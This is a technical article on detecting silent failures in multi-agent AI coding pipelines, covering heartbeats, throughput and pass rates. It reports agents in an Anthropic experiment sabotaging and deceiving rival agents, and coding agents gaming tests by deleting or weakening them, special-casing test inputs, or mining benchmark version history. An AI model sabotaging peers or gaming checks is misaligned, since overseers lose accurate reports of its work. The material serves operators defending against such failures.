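3. A logging function printed the error to standard output, the channel that the calling script read as data. The script therefore saved the text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" in a cache, as if it were a summary.
4. The model in the second pass had instructions to find themes across the summaries. It read the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
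5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important fix was a single redirection in the script that sent error messages to a separate channel. Wu also cleaned up malformed characters and told the model not to invent facts, but considers such instructions the last line of defence.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and considers it worse than a gray failure, because the user receives convincing false content, whereas a gray failure only leaves a detector with nothing to report. The golden signals could still have helped here. The chain began with an ordinary HTTP 400, and an alert on rejected requests at the adapter could have caught it before the digest went out. An alert on failed jobs would have missed it because the job finished. Operators should count errors where they first occur, before another component can turn them into text.

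### When the monitoring itself stops working

For months, 67 of the governance checks tested nothing. The program that ran them read each check's code from one field of a configuration file, but these 67 had their code in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran an empty string, which raises no error, and recorded a pass. Wu found out only after deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to catch and seeing the check pass anyway. Because of an earlier bug, the audit's summary counted checks that returned "fail" but ignored those that crashed, so it reported that every rule held while some checks could not run.

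A watchdog, a script that monitors other parts of the system, also stopped for seven days. A text-processing tool on the Mac aborted when it met an invalid character, and that stopped the script. The watchdog had an alarm for its own failure, but the old version of bash had disabled it, and nothing else checked whether the watchdog was running.

Wu then checked whether the governance audit could have caught each of the first 15 incidents beforehand. It could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. After the repairs, the audit would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

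The way incidents were selected helps explain the zero. The study included an incident only if all the automated indicators, including the audit, stayed healthy, so it would normally have excluded any fault that the audit could fully detect. As Wu acknowledges, the same selection explains why unit tests discovered almost none of the incidents. Neither result shows how many faults the tests and checks stopped before they could do harm. The 13 repeats are also easier to block than new faults, because Wu wrote the new checks with these incidents in mind.

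People reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, noticing for example that a digest seemed shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, without coding, and reports that this still finds more problems than the automated checks do. The 70% figure probably reflects an unusually attentive operator, and it covers only failures that had already passed every automated check. It also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest may go undetected for more than 60 days.

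Wu and Claude classified the incidents without an independent rater, and Claude had also helped build the assistant, write the postmortems and draft the paper. The study is good evidence that these failures happen in a heavily tested system, and it describes the mechanisms specifically enough for other operators to look for them. Its percentages come from one system over eight weeks, which is too narrow a sample to estimate rates for agent pipelines in general.

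### Heartbeats and the age of the last good result

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at intervals to show that it is running. A heartbeat sent by a timer can continue while the program does nothing useful. In one of Wu's incidents, an agent finished a task and saved some notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, but the assistant's software treated any text in that file as an instruction to run a status routine. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every user message with a short acknowledgement code, which another component removed before delivery. The user received nothing, although the model was running the whole time.

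A better heartbeat records progress. The merging agent in the example pipeline could update a timestamp each time it merges a change that passes its tests, and a separate program could raise an alarm when the timestamp gets too old. For Wu's assistant, the equivalent would be the time of the last delivered reply, compared with the time of the last user message, because an old timestamp is harmless if nobody has asked for anything.

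The right age limit depends on how often good results normally arrive. Suppose the pipeline produces 100 a day at random times, so the average gap is 14.4 minutes. The chance that a gap exceeds t minutes is then e^(−t/14.4). To keep false alarms to about one a month, or one in 3,000 gaps, the operator sets t to 14.4 × ln 3,000, which is about 115 minutes. A complete stop will trigger the alarm within two hours. If good results fall to 50 a day, the alarm will go off about once a day. If they fall only to 90, it will go off about once a fortnight instead of once a month, which few people would notice. A queue that empties at night needs a longer limit then.

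The age of the last good result is therefore a strong signal of a stoppage but a weak signal of partial degradation. It is also only as reliable as the test that decides whether a result is good. The refund change passed its tests, so it would have reset the timestamp.

A job that has never run has no last result whose age can be checked, so monitoring has to start from a list of the results that should exist, as Wu's now does. A program regularly compares the list of registered jobs with what the Mac's scheduler is set to run. An early version also corrected differences, but a bug created the same duplicate entry three times. Wu now allows the program to report differences but not to change anything.

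### Alerts that survive the failure

The nine-hour outage in Wu's study stopped the gateway, the component that carries messages between the assistant and its user. Three safeguards should have revealed the outage. A filter for quiet hours blocked alerts on both channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A program that checked the gateway logged a warning but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without testing whether the gateway worked. Alerts about the gateway now bypass it.

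Wu's watchdog also updates a file while it is working, and an independent job checks the file's age. This covers the failure that lasted seven days. But if both run on the same Mac, a power cut or a frozen operating system will stop them together. A monitor on another machine doesn't depend on that Mac and can raise an alarm when expected messages stop arriving.

### "Nothing found" and "not allowed to look"

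The longest silence lasted 60 days and involved backups to an external drive. The backups failed with a permission error, and Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The operating system's log finally showed that macOS does not let scheduled jobs read the whole disk by default. The same restriction had blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty lists that were recorded as normal in the diagnosis. Wu's tools now save their error messages separately and label a blocked attempt as `sandbox_denied`.

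Anthropic had a much larger problem of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a flag intended for internal use disabled the filters that block help with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. It also disabled the logging of suspicious conversations, so anyone who looked for them in the logs would have found none. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges.

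Anthropic later had a model search all the human messages from that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately sought dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap should have been easy to notice earlier, because a working filter would be expected to flag at least some of the testers' conversations. Monitoring tools can expose such gaps by reporting how many items they examined as well as how many problems they found, and on the contractors' platforms the number examined would have been zero from the first day.

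## Throughput

Throughput is the amount of work a system completes per unit of time. For the example pipeline, the natural unit of work is a task that the queue marks complete. Operators also plot commits, lines of code and messages per hour, because agents produce many of them and standard tools count them automatically. Those figures measure activity rather than completed work, since an agent can write a thousand lines without finishing a task.

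A commit, a saved change to a codebase, used to suggest that a developer had accepted the change. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor*, the share of developers using the code editor Cursor who let agents commit without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Commit counts can also jump when nobody is doing more work. Amplifying (2026), which tracks public code on GitHub, counts almost no commits from Cursor's agents before February 2026, because Cursor only began labeling them around then.

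| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Commits, lines, messages or tool calls per hour | Whether anything got finished |
| Throughput | Tasks marked complete per day | Whether the results were usable |
| Goodput | Completed tasks per day whose results turn out to be usable | Recent faults that nobody has found yet |
| Backlog age | Time that unfinished tasks have been waiting | The quality of finished tasks |

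Backlog age is useful because a count of finished work leaves out stuck tasks. By Little's law, the average time a task spends in a stable system equals the average number of tasks in progress divided by average throughput. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) gives the example of a team that finishes 10 changes a week with 20 in progress, so each takes two weeks on average. If AI lets the team work on 40 at once but throughput stays at 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks. Averages can hide a few very old tasks, so the operator should also plot the age of the oldest ones.

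### More closures, less usable work

Suppose the example pipeline closes 100 tasks a day, and people later reopen or replace 10% of them. Goodput is 90 tasks a day. After a change to the planner's prompt, closures rise to 130 a day, but the share reopened or replaced rises to 45%, so goodput falls to 130 × 0.55, or about 72 a day. The closure chart shows a 30% improvement, although usable work has fallen by about a fifth.

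Some of the extra closures are failed tasks being closed again. If every closure has a 45% chance of failing, a task needs an average of 1/0.55, or 1.8, closures before it stays closed, up from 1.1. If 90 new tasks arrive each day, the old pipeline just keeps pace. The new one would need 164 closures a day to keep pace but makes only 130, so its backlog grows by 18 or 19 tasks a day. After four weeks, more than 500 tasks are waiting, which is about a week of usable output.

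The operator learns about goodput late. Suppose half of all reopenings happen within a week of closure. A week after closing, only 22.5% of the new version's tasks have been reopened, which suggests a goodput of 101 a day, compared with 95 for the old version's tasks at the same age. The operator would see a 6% gain, even though they compared tasks of equal age. They can correct the estimate using past data on how long reopenings take, if that timing hasn't changed too.

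Amplifying allows for a similar delay by ending its window about ten days back, so that recent pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a merge) have time to be merged or rejected. It found that 72.7% of pull requests from Cursor's background agent were merged in the eight weeks to 18 October 2026. Acceptance is closer to goodput than a commit count, but a merged change can still be wrong, and the refund task would have counted as usable for five weeks.

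### Why a fall is more informative than a rise

A task in the example pipeline closes only after the planner, coders, reviewer and merging agent have all done their parts, so a stoppage at any stage lowers throughput. If throughput falls and the operator has ruled out an empty queue and a run of unusually large tasks, something is usually blocked.

A rise in throughput has many more possible causes. The pipeline may have improved, but the planner may also be splitting work into smaller tasks, the queue may contain easier tasks, or the reviewer may have stopped checking. Several of these are forms of degradation, so a rise alone is weak evidence that the pipeline has improved or degraded.

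Throughput can also fall because the pipeline has improved. Suppose the reviewer starts running each change instead of only reading it, and closures drop from 130 to 85 a day while the reopened share drops from 45% to 5%. Goodput rises from 72 to 81 a day. Reviews take longer, as they might in a blockage, but the extra time contains tool calls, and the reviewer then sends more changes back. In a blockage, tasks mostly wait or the same call repeats.

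Organisations can go through something similar when they adopt AI. RDEL's *How can engineering leaders calculate the return on their AI investments?* summarises an account by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, in which productivity drops temporarily, partly because people spend time checking AI output. DORA warns that leaders often mistake this drop for failure and withdraw funding.

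### Cursor's browser

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) describes a Cursor experiment in which a large fleet of coding agents, all of equal status, claimed tasks through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents held locks too long, did not release them or failed while holding them, and 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. An operator who had expanded the fleet from three agents to 20 might have seen total throughput stay flat, so throughput per agent is worth plotting too.

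Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Work continued for long periods without progress, though a commit chart could have looked healthy throughout.

In the design that scaled, planning agents created tasks and worker agents finished them. Cursor also removed an "integrator" that checked and merged everyone's work. Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that hundreds of workers had to pass through this one gate. The reviewer and merging agent form the same kind of gate in the example pipeline. Removing them would probably raise closures, but it would also eliminate the last check.

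Cursor's agents spent about a week building a web browser, FastRender. The published figures are enormous, and they vary:

- Lin first reported over 1 million lines of code. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, put it at about 1.6 million, and Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) at over 3 million.
- Lin's later account gives a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour and 10 million tool calls over the week. In an interview with Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin recalled about 2,000 agents at once and "thousands of commits per hour".
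- Willison counted nearly 30,000 commits in the project. Even if the agents made all of them in one week, the average is under 180 an hour.

Two days after Cursor's announcement, a developer tried to build the browser and reported 34 compilation errors (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). The developer found no commit among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly. Cursor had merged recent pull requests despite failing automated checks, and had not pointed readers to any version known to work.

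Wilson Lin replied on Hacker News that the public code was a "live incubator" for research into how agents work together. He had since merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build and the automated checks. He wrote that the system could leave the code incomplete at times but "does converge". Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, confirmed that he could then build and run the browser, though it had some faults in displaying pages. Lin also told him that Cursor never intended the browser as production software.

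Lin defends the temporary errors as a deliberate tradeoff. When Cursor required every commit to be fully correct, one typo could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with each other's attempts. Stricter checking did lower throughput here, but largely because it blocked work, so this is only a partial counterexample to the usual interpretation of a fall in throughput. Cursor relaxed the rule and reports that the error rate stayed "small and constant".

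Code can have a constant error rate and still almost never compile. Suppose 5% of commits break the build and each break lasts another 100 commits. By Little's law, an average of 0.05 × 100, or five, breaks are present at a time. If they occur independently, the chance that a random snapshot has none is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If each break lasts only five commits, the chance is 78%. Lin told Willison that fixes come "after a few commits", which is hard to reconcile with 100 broken commits in a row, although 100 commits take only six minutes at the peak rate. Lin suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot and repair it before release. The age of the last snapshot that builds would then be more informative to an operator than the number of commits since.

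A successful build is a weak test of code quality. Software Improvement Group, which sells code analysis, rated FastRender's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems it sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase rated 4. Using a single agent, embedding-shapes built a simpler browser in three days that displays basic web pages with 20,000 lines of code. The two projects differ in scope, so their line counts don't rank them, but the comparison shows that lines of code are a poor measure of what a user gets.

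### Sixteen agents on one bug

A fleet can also lose most of its useful output even when no agent is waiting for a lock. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes sixteen agents that wrote a compiler without an orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by creating a lock file for it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Each lock covered only one task, whereas Cursor's agents had all competed for one shared file.

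Running the agents in parallel worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different test. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single huge job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. All 16 agents were busy, so token and commit counts may well have looked normal, but running 16 agents brought no benefit over running one.

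Carlini divided the work again with the help of GCC, an established compiler that he could trust:

1. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that the agents' compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the program moved some of those files back to GCC to narrow the search.

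Different agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another search.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler for just under $20,000. It can build Linux for three processor families, although it relies on GCC for one start-up stage on x86 machines. The code it generates runs less efficiently than code GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed by the compiler's code. Heavy activity can therefore produce a working result, and Carlini credits much of the progress to good tests. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks.

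An operator could detect overwriting by measuring what share of the lines changed yesterday still exist today. That share should drop when agents keep replacing one another's fixes. It also drops during a planned rewrite, so the operator would need to check which files changed. Duplication is a particular risk when all the agents run on the same model. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave their separate working copies of the code the same name.

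### Busy agents with incompatible instructions

In another of these experiments, from August 2026, Anthropic told three agents to migrate the same Python backend, each to a different language. At first, the agents did not know about one another. Over four hours, they came to assume that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out and disguised their own programs.

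At most one of the three agents' versions could end up as the backend, so at least two-thirds of the migrations were bound to be wasted. An activity dashboard would probably still have shown three productive agents writing code, deploying new versions and restarting services. Even a label on the live version might have been wrong, because one agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's.

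Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often with the agents cleaning up and asking for a human. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Activity would have stayed high in the unsettled runs and fallen in the others, so a fall could mean either that the agents had done the right thing by calling a truce or that one agent had shut out the other two. The time each deployed version stayed live would have been more useful, since versions that last only minutes suggest a conflict regardless of the number of deployments.

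Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged, apparently because they conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 merged most of its work while also sharing files. Every version of the game was bad, with baffling controls and a pace unsuited to humans. The merge rate was a reasonable measure of coordination, but not of the game's quality.

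The gap between activity and completed work was widest when agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

A count of outputs is more informative when each output is checked before it is counted. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and another agent decide whether each finding was new and valid. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. However, about half of the group's findings came from code that the separate agents were not told to search. Within the same code, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate per token.

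### Throughput and stability across companies

These cases involve unusual projects, but data from ordinary software companies shows a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at about 700 firms, comparing changes at firms that adopted AI tools early with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished issues, which close once the code is in use, showed no statistically significant rise, and the estimates rule out a rise larger than 12%. Predicted issue length did not change, so larger issues probably don't explain the gap between code output and finished issues.

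Code review explains much of it, since reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The result relies on the assumption that the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths, and it concerns people using agents, with humans still reviewing the work. A pipeline whose reviewer is also an agent might not slow down at review but could let more bad work through.

More recent figures from CircleCI, the testing company that publishes Confident Commit, show the same gap between starting work and finishing it. From the first quarter of 2026 to August, daily activity rose 40% on branches for new features but only 17% on the main branch. Success rates on the main branch recovered over the same period, so more activity does not necessarily bring worse results. At Spotify, monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI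 Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo changes.

TechTarget reports that in DORA's 2024 survey of 3,000 people, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed about 5,000 people in June and July, found that adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability. Google Cloud attributes the instability to more changes passing through weak controls, such as poor automated tests.

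DORA's wording sometimes implies that AI causes these effects, but the survey can't establish that. RedMonk (2025) quotes the underlying estimate, which compares two otherwise similar people and predicts what the one with higher AI adoption "will report". The data are therefore self-reports from different people, not before-and-after measurements of the same team. They also predate the agent fleets of 2026 and mostly concern people working with AI tools.

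DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (April 2026) defines high performance as high throughput combined with low instability. It draws on the 2025 survey rather than new measurements. In its sample calculator, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after AI adoption, an increase that InfoQ (2026) describes as an assumption. At those rates, 100 changes would yield 94 successful ones instead of 95. A throughput gain of just over 1% would restore the number of successful changes but might not make up for the lost value, since one failed change can take a whole service down.

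## Pass rates

A pass rate is the number of results that pass a set of tests, divided by the number of attempts. It is a better indicator of the quality of the work than throughput is, because the tests at least run the code. But it depends on what the operator counts as a pass, which attempts go into the denominator, and who wrote the tests.

Suppose the example pipeline receives 100 tasks in a week. The agents abandon ten because they run out of time or get stuck. Of the other 90, 72 pass their tests at the first attempt and 14 more pass after a retry. The operator can report four different pass rates for the same week:

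| Denominator | Passed at first attempt | Passed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agents finished (90) | 80% | 96% |
| Tasks the operator assigned (100) | 72% | 86% |

Who wrote the tests matters because a test can catch only the mistakes its writer allowed for. In the refund task, the third coding agent did not test any refund from a later month, so the pass showed only that two agents working from the same description had not contradicted each other.

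### Abandoned tasks and retries

Suppose the agents abandon 25 tasks the following week, most of them hard, and 74 of the remaining 75 eventually pass. The pass rate for finished tasks rises from 96% to 99%, although the pipeline delivers 12 fewer passing changes. Dividing by assigned tasks instead avoids this, provided that a task still open after a fixed time counts as a failure.

Retries can hide a decline even when the pass rate uses the right denominator. Suppose a fault cuts the chance of a correct attempt from 60% to 10%, and the tests pass every correct attempt plus a tenth of the wrong ones. The first-attempt pass rate falls from 64% to 19%. If the pipeline allows ten independent attempts, the final pass rate falls only from nearly 100% to 88%. The share of passing changes that are wrong rises from 6% to 47%, because far more attempts are now wrong and the tests still pass a tenth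 of the wrong ones.

### A rising rate while every kind of task gets worse

A change in the mix of tasks can reverse the trend in the overall rate:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on hard tasks | 60% | 50% |
| Pass rate on easy tasks | 95% | 90% |
| Share of easy tasks | 50% | 80% |
| Overall pass rate | 77.5% | 82% |

The overall pass rate can rise while the pass rate within each group falls, if the mix of groups changes. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To remove the effect of the changed mix, the operator applies the new pass rates to the old mix, which gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%, or 70%. On a constant mix, the pass rate has fallen by 7.5 points, while the dashboard shows a gain of 4.5.

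The correction works only if the agents cannot change the categories. A planner that splits one hard task into four easy ones changes the mix. Relabelling can even raise both groups' pass rates, as when tasks with a 75% pass rate move from an easy group that averages more than 75% to a hard group that averages less. The operator should classify each request before the planner sees it and count it once, even if the planner splits it.

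### Passing once and passing every time

A single run per task cannot show whether the pipeline would succeed again. Pass^k is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all pass, which is pᵏ for a task with success probability p. A monthly export job that succeeds 90% of the time has a 28% chance of running for a year without a failure (0.9¹²).

Two pipelines with the same average pass rate can have very different pass^5 scores. If one passes each task 80% of the time, its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the other always passes eight tasks in ten and always fails the other two, its pass^5 is 80%. The second is easier to manage, because the operator can send the two kinds of task it fails to a person.

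If c of n runs of a task pass, the usual estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. With four passes in five runs and k = 2, this gives 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% instead gives 64%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. The operator then averages the per-task estimates across tasks.

A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs passes. If a pipeline retries until its tests pass, its reported pass rate is close to pass@k, which is useful only if the tests reliably separate good attempts from bad ones.

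### Passing tests with insecure code

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied security, which ordinary tests seldom cover. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, four multi-agent and three single-agent. The tasks came from two datasets, one in which agents write a secure version of insecure code and one in which they repair known vulnerabilities. The researchers dropped 20 runs that timed out, crashed or stopped midway, which left 1,030 traces.

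They counted a result as a silent failure only if it met four conditions:

1. The code had no syntax errors.
2. It passed the available functional checks, including any tests.
3. A security scanner reported a severe problem, or a scoring formula found a risky pattern, such as user input near a command that runs on the machine.
4. A researcher read the code and confirmed a relevant weakness.

The first three conditions produced 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170. A second researcher independently classified 35 cases, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). In one confirmed case, the agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

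The 170 failures are about one in six of the 1,030 traces. The share would be higher among changes that passed their tests, since the traces also include code that failed its tests.

The multi-agent frameworks produced 115 of the failures. Bai and colleagues traced each one to the earliest role whose output showed the weakness:

| Where the weakness began | Failures |
|---|---|
| The plan left out a security requirement | 31 |
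| The design left out or weakened a protection | 29 |
| The design added a new weakness | 27 |
| The code, with no review afterwards | 20 |
| The code, in other runs | 6 |
| Patterns involving a quality-assurance role | 2 |

About three-quarters therefore began before the coding stage. In one case, the planner split a file-reading task into steps but left out the requirement to keep user-supplied paths inside a safe folder. The engineer implemented the plan as written, and the reviewer checked that the function was complete and approved it. Much as in the refund example, each later agent did its own part of a task that was already missing a requirement.

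Bai and colleagues found that reviewers rarely flagged these weaknesses. But the study covered only weaknesses that survived into the final code, so it cannot show how many others reviewers caught.

The single-agent frameworks produced 55 failures, about 12% of planned runs, compared with 19% for the multi-agent frameworks. New weaknesses made up 36% of multi-agent failures and 20% of single-agent ones, partly because two multi-agent frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, generated extra configuration files and templates. Incomplete defences made up 17% of multi-agent failures and 29% of single-agent ones. Missing defences made up about half of the failures in both groups.

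Failures also clustered on the same tasks. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these cases account for 107 of the 170. All seven frameworks used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the study cannot separate the model's influence from that of the tasks or prompts. The researchers also chose tasks to find varied failures rather than to represent ordinary work. The one-in-six figure should not be applied to other pipelines, but the mechanism is general enough to justify scanning every file a pipeline produces, including unrequested ones.

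### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Maintainers can reject correct code if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark grades changes with tests that the model does not see.

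Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, approval was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the issue.

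If the gap between pass rate and quality were constant, an operator could still use the pass rate to detect degradation, because the two would move together. METR's results suggest that the gap varies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but maintainers approved barely more of Opus 4's changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, only three more than Opus 4, yet its code quality was noticeably better. An operator watching only the tests would have placed most of the improvement at the upgrade to Opus 4 instead of the upgrade to Sonnet 4.5.

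The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The changes were also small, with human versions averaging 17 lines. In METR's earlier study of 18 tasks, which used its own staff as reviewers, the average was over 500 lines, so METR advises against comparing the two results directly.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its grading takes into account whether maintainers would merge a change. Maintainers define "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging, and any blocker reduces the score to zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total that also covers qualities such as readability.

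One task asks for a function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error channel. The output is identical today, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker.

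Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter criteria and larger tasks. It also tests for thoroughness, for example by checking whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place fixes the same bug in a neighbouring one. These are some of the October scores:

| Model | Newer version (2.0) | Older version (1.1) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
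| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is a lower bound on the share of its changes that maintainers would merge, because a change can clear every blocker and still lose points on style.

SWE-2 ranked third among the eight models tested on the older version and sixth on the newer one, so the choice of standard can change which model looks best. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check its grading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, labels the older version "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

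### Agents that change the test

Deleting a failing test is only one of the ways in which a coding agent can raise the pass rate without writing better code:

| What the agent does | Number of tests | Test files | How the operator can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a failing test | Falls | Change | Count the tests that ran |
| Weakens what a test expects | Stays the same | Change | Compare with a protected copy |
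| Writes code that recognises the test's input | Stays the same | Stay the same | Run the test with new values |

In the refund task, a coder could write a query that returned the right total for the order number in the test and nothing useful for any other order. Both the test count and the test files would look normal.

Agents can also find an answer without touching the tests. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), collects runs in which agents exploited the setup of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The original setup exposed each project's full version history, which can contain the fix. CAIS now hides the history until grading and blocks network access.

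The operator can track the share of passing changes that also alter existing tests, and read a sample of those changes when the share jumps. Banning test edits entirely is rarely practical. For example, when the shop adds refunds to its monthly export, any old test that expects a total without refunds has to change.

### Tests the agents cannot see

The most direct protection is to run a separate, hidden set of tests after the coders have finished, from a copy they can't read or edit. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is then also a signal. If the visible rate stays at 96% while the hidden rate falls from 88% to 80%, the coders are probably fitting their work to the visible tests. The hidden tests lose their value if the pipeline sends detailed results from them back to the coders.

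Hidden tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name.

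Those flaws affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The best models had reached 80.3%. Passing every sound task would yield about 70%, so those models must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

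Lu and colleagues use a quick check for tests that agents write: they run the tests on the original code, where the tests must fail. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did. It would not have helped with the refund task. The original export had no refunds, so the third coder's test would have failed on the old code, as required, and still missed the wrong date.

### A reference implementation as judge

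When a trusted program already does the same job as the new one, the operator can run both on many inputs and compare the outputs. Carlini applied the same idea when using GCC to isolate compiler bugs. Cognition quotes a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the goal is to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. The hidden grader compares the new code's answers with NetworkX's, including on edge cases such as empty graphs, and separately measures speed.

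This method suits migrations and speed improvements, where the correct behaviour already exists. Nobody has to predict which inputs will cause trouble, but any mistakes in the reference become part of the standard. New features have no older program to match, but there may be other trusted records to check them against. Comparing the refund export with a year of past bank statements would have revealed the error as soon as the comparison reached an order refunded in a later month.

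### Canary tasks

Canary tasks make pass rates comparable over time because the operator runs the same tasks in the same proportions, even as the real queue changes. The operator also learns within minutes whether a canary passed. Each canary should use the same planner, tools and model provider as real work, but should not change live code.

Task difficulty strongly affects how soon a decline becomes visible. If a fault halves the odds of success on every task, a task that normally passes 50% of the time drops to 33%. By the formula given earlier, detecting that drop takes about 133 runs each before and after the fault. A task that normally passes 98% of the time drops only to 96%, which takes about 1,200 runs each before and after to detect. Tasks that the pipeline almost always passes are therefore good for detecting a complete breakdown but poor for detecting a modest decline. Using tasks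 with known answers doesn't guarantee sensitivity, and Anthropic's evaluations missed the Claude Code regression.

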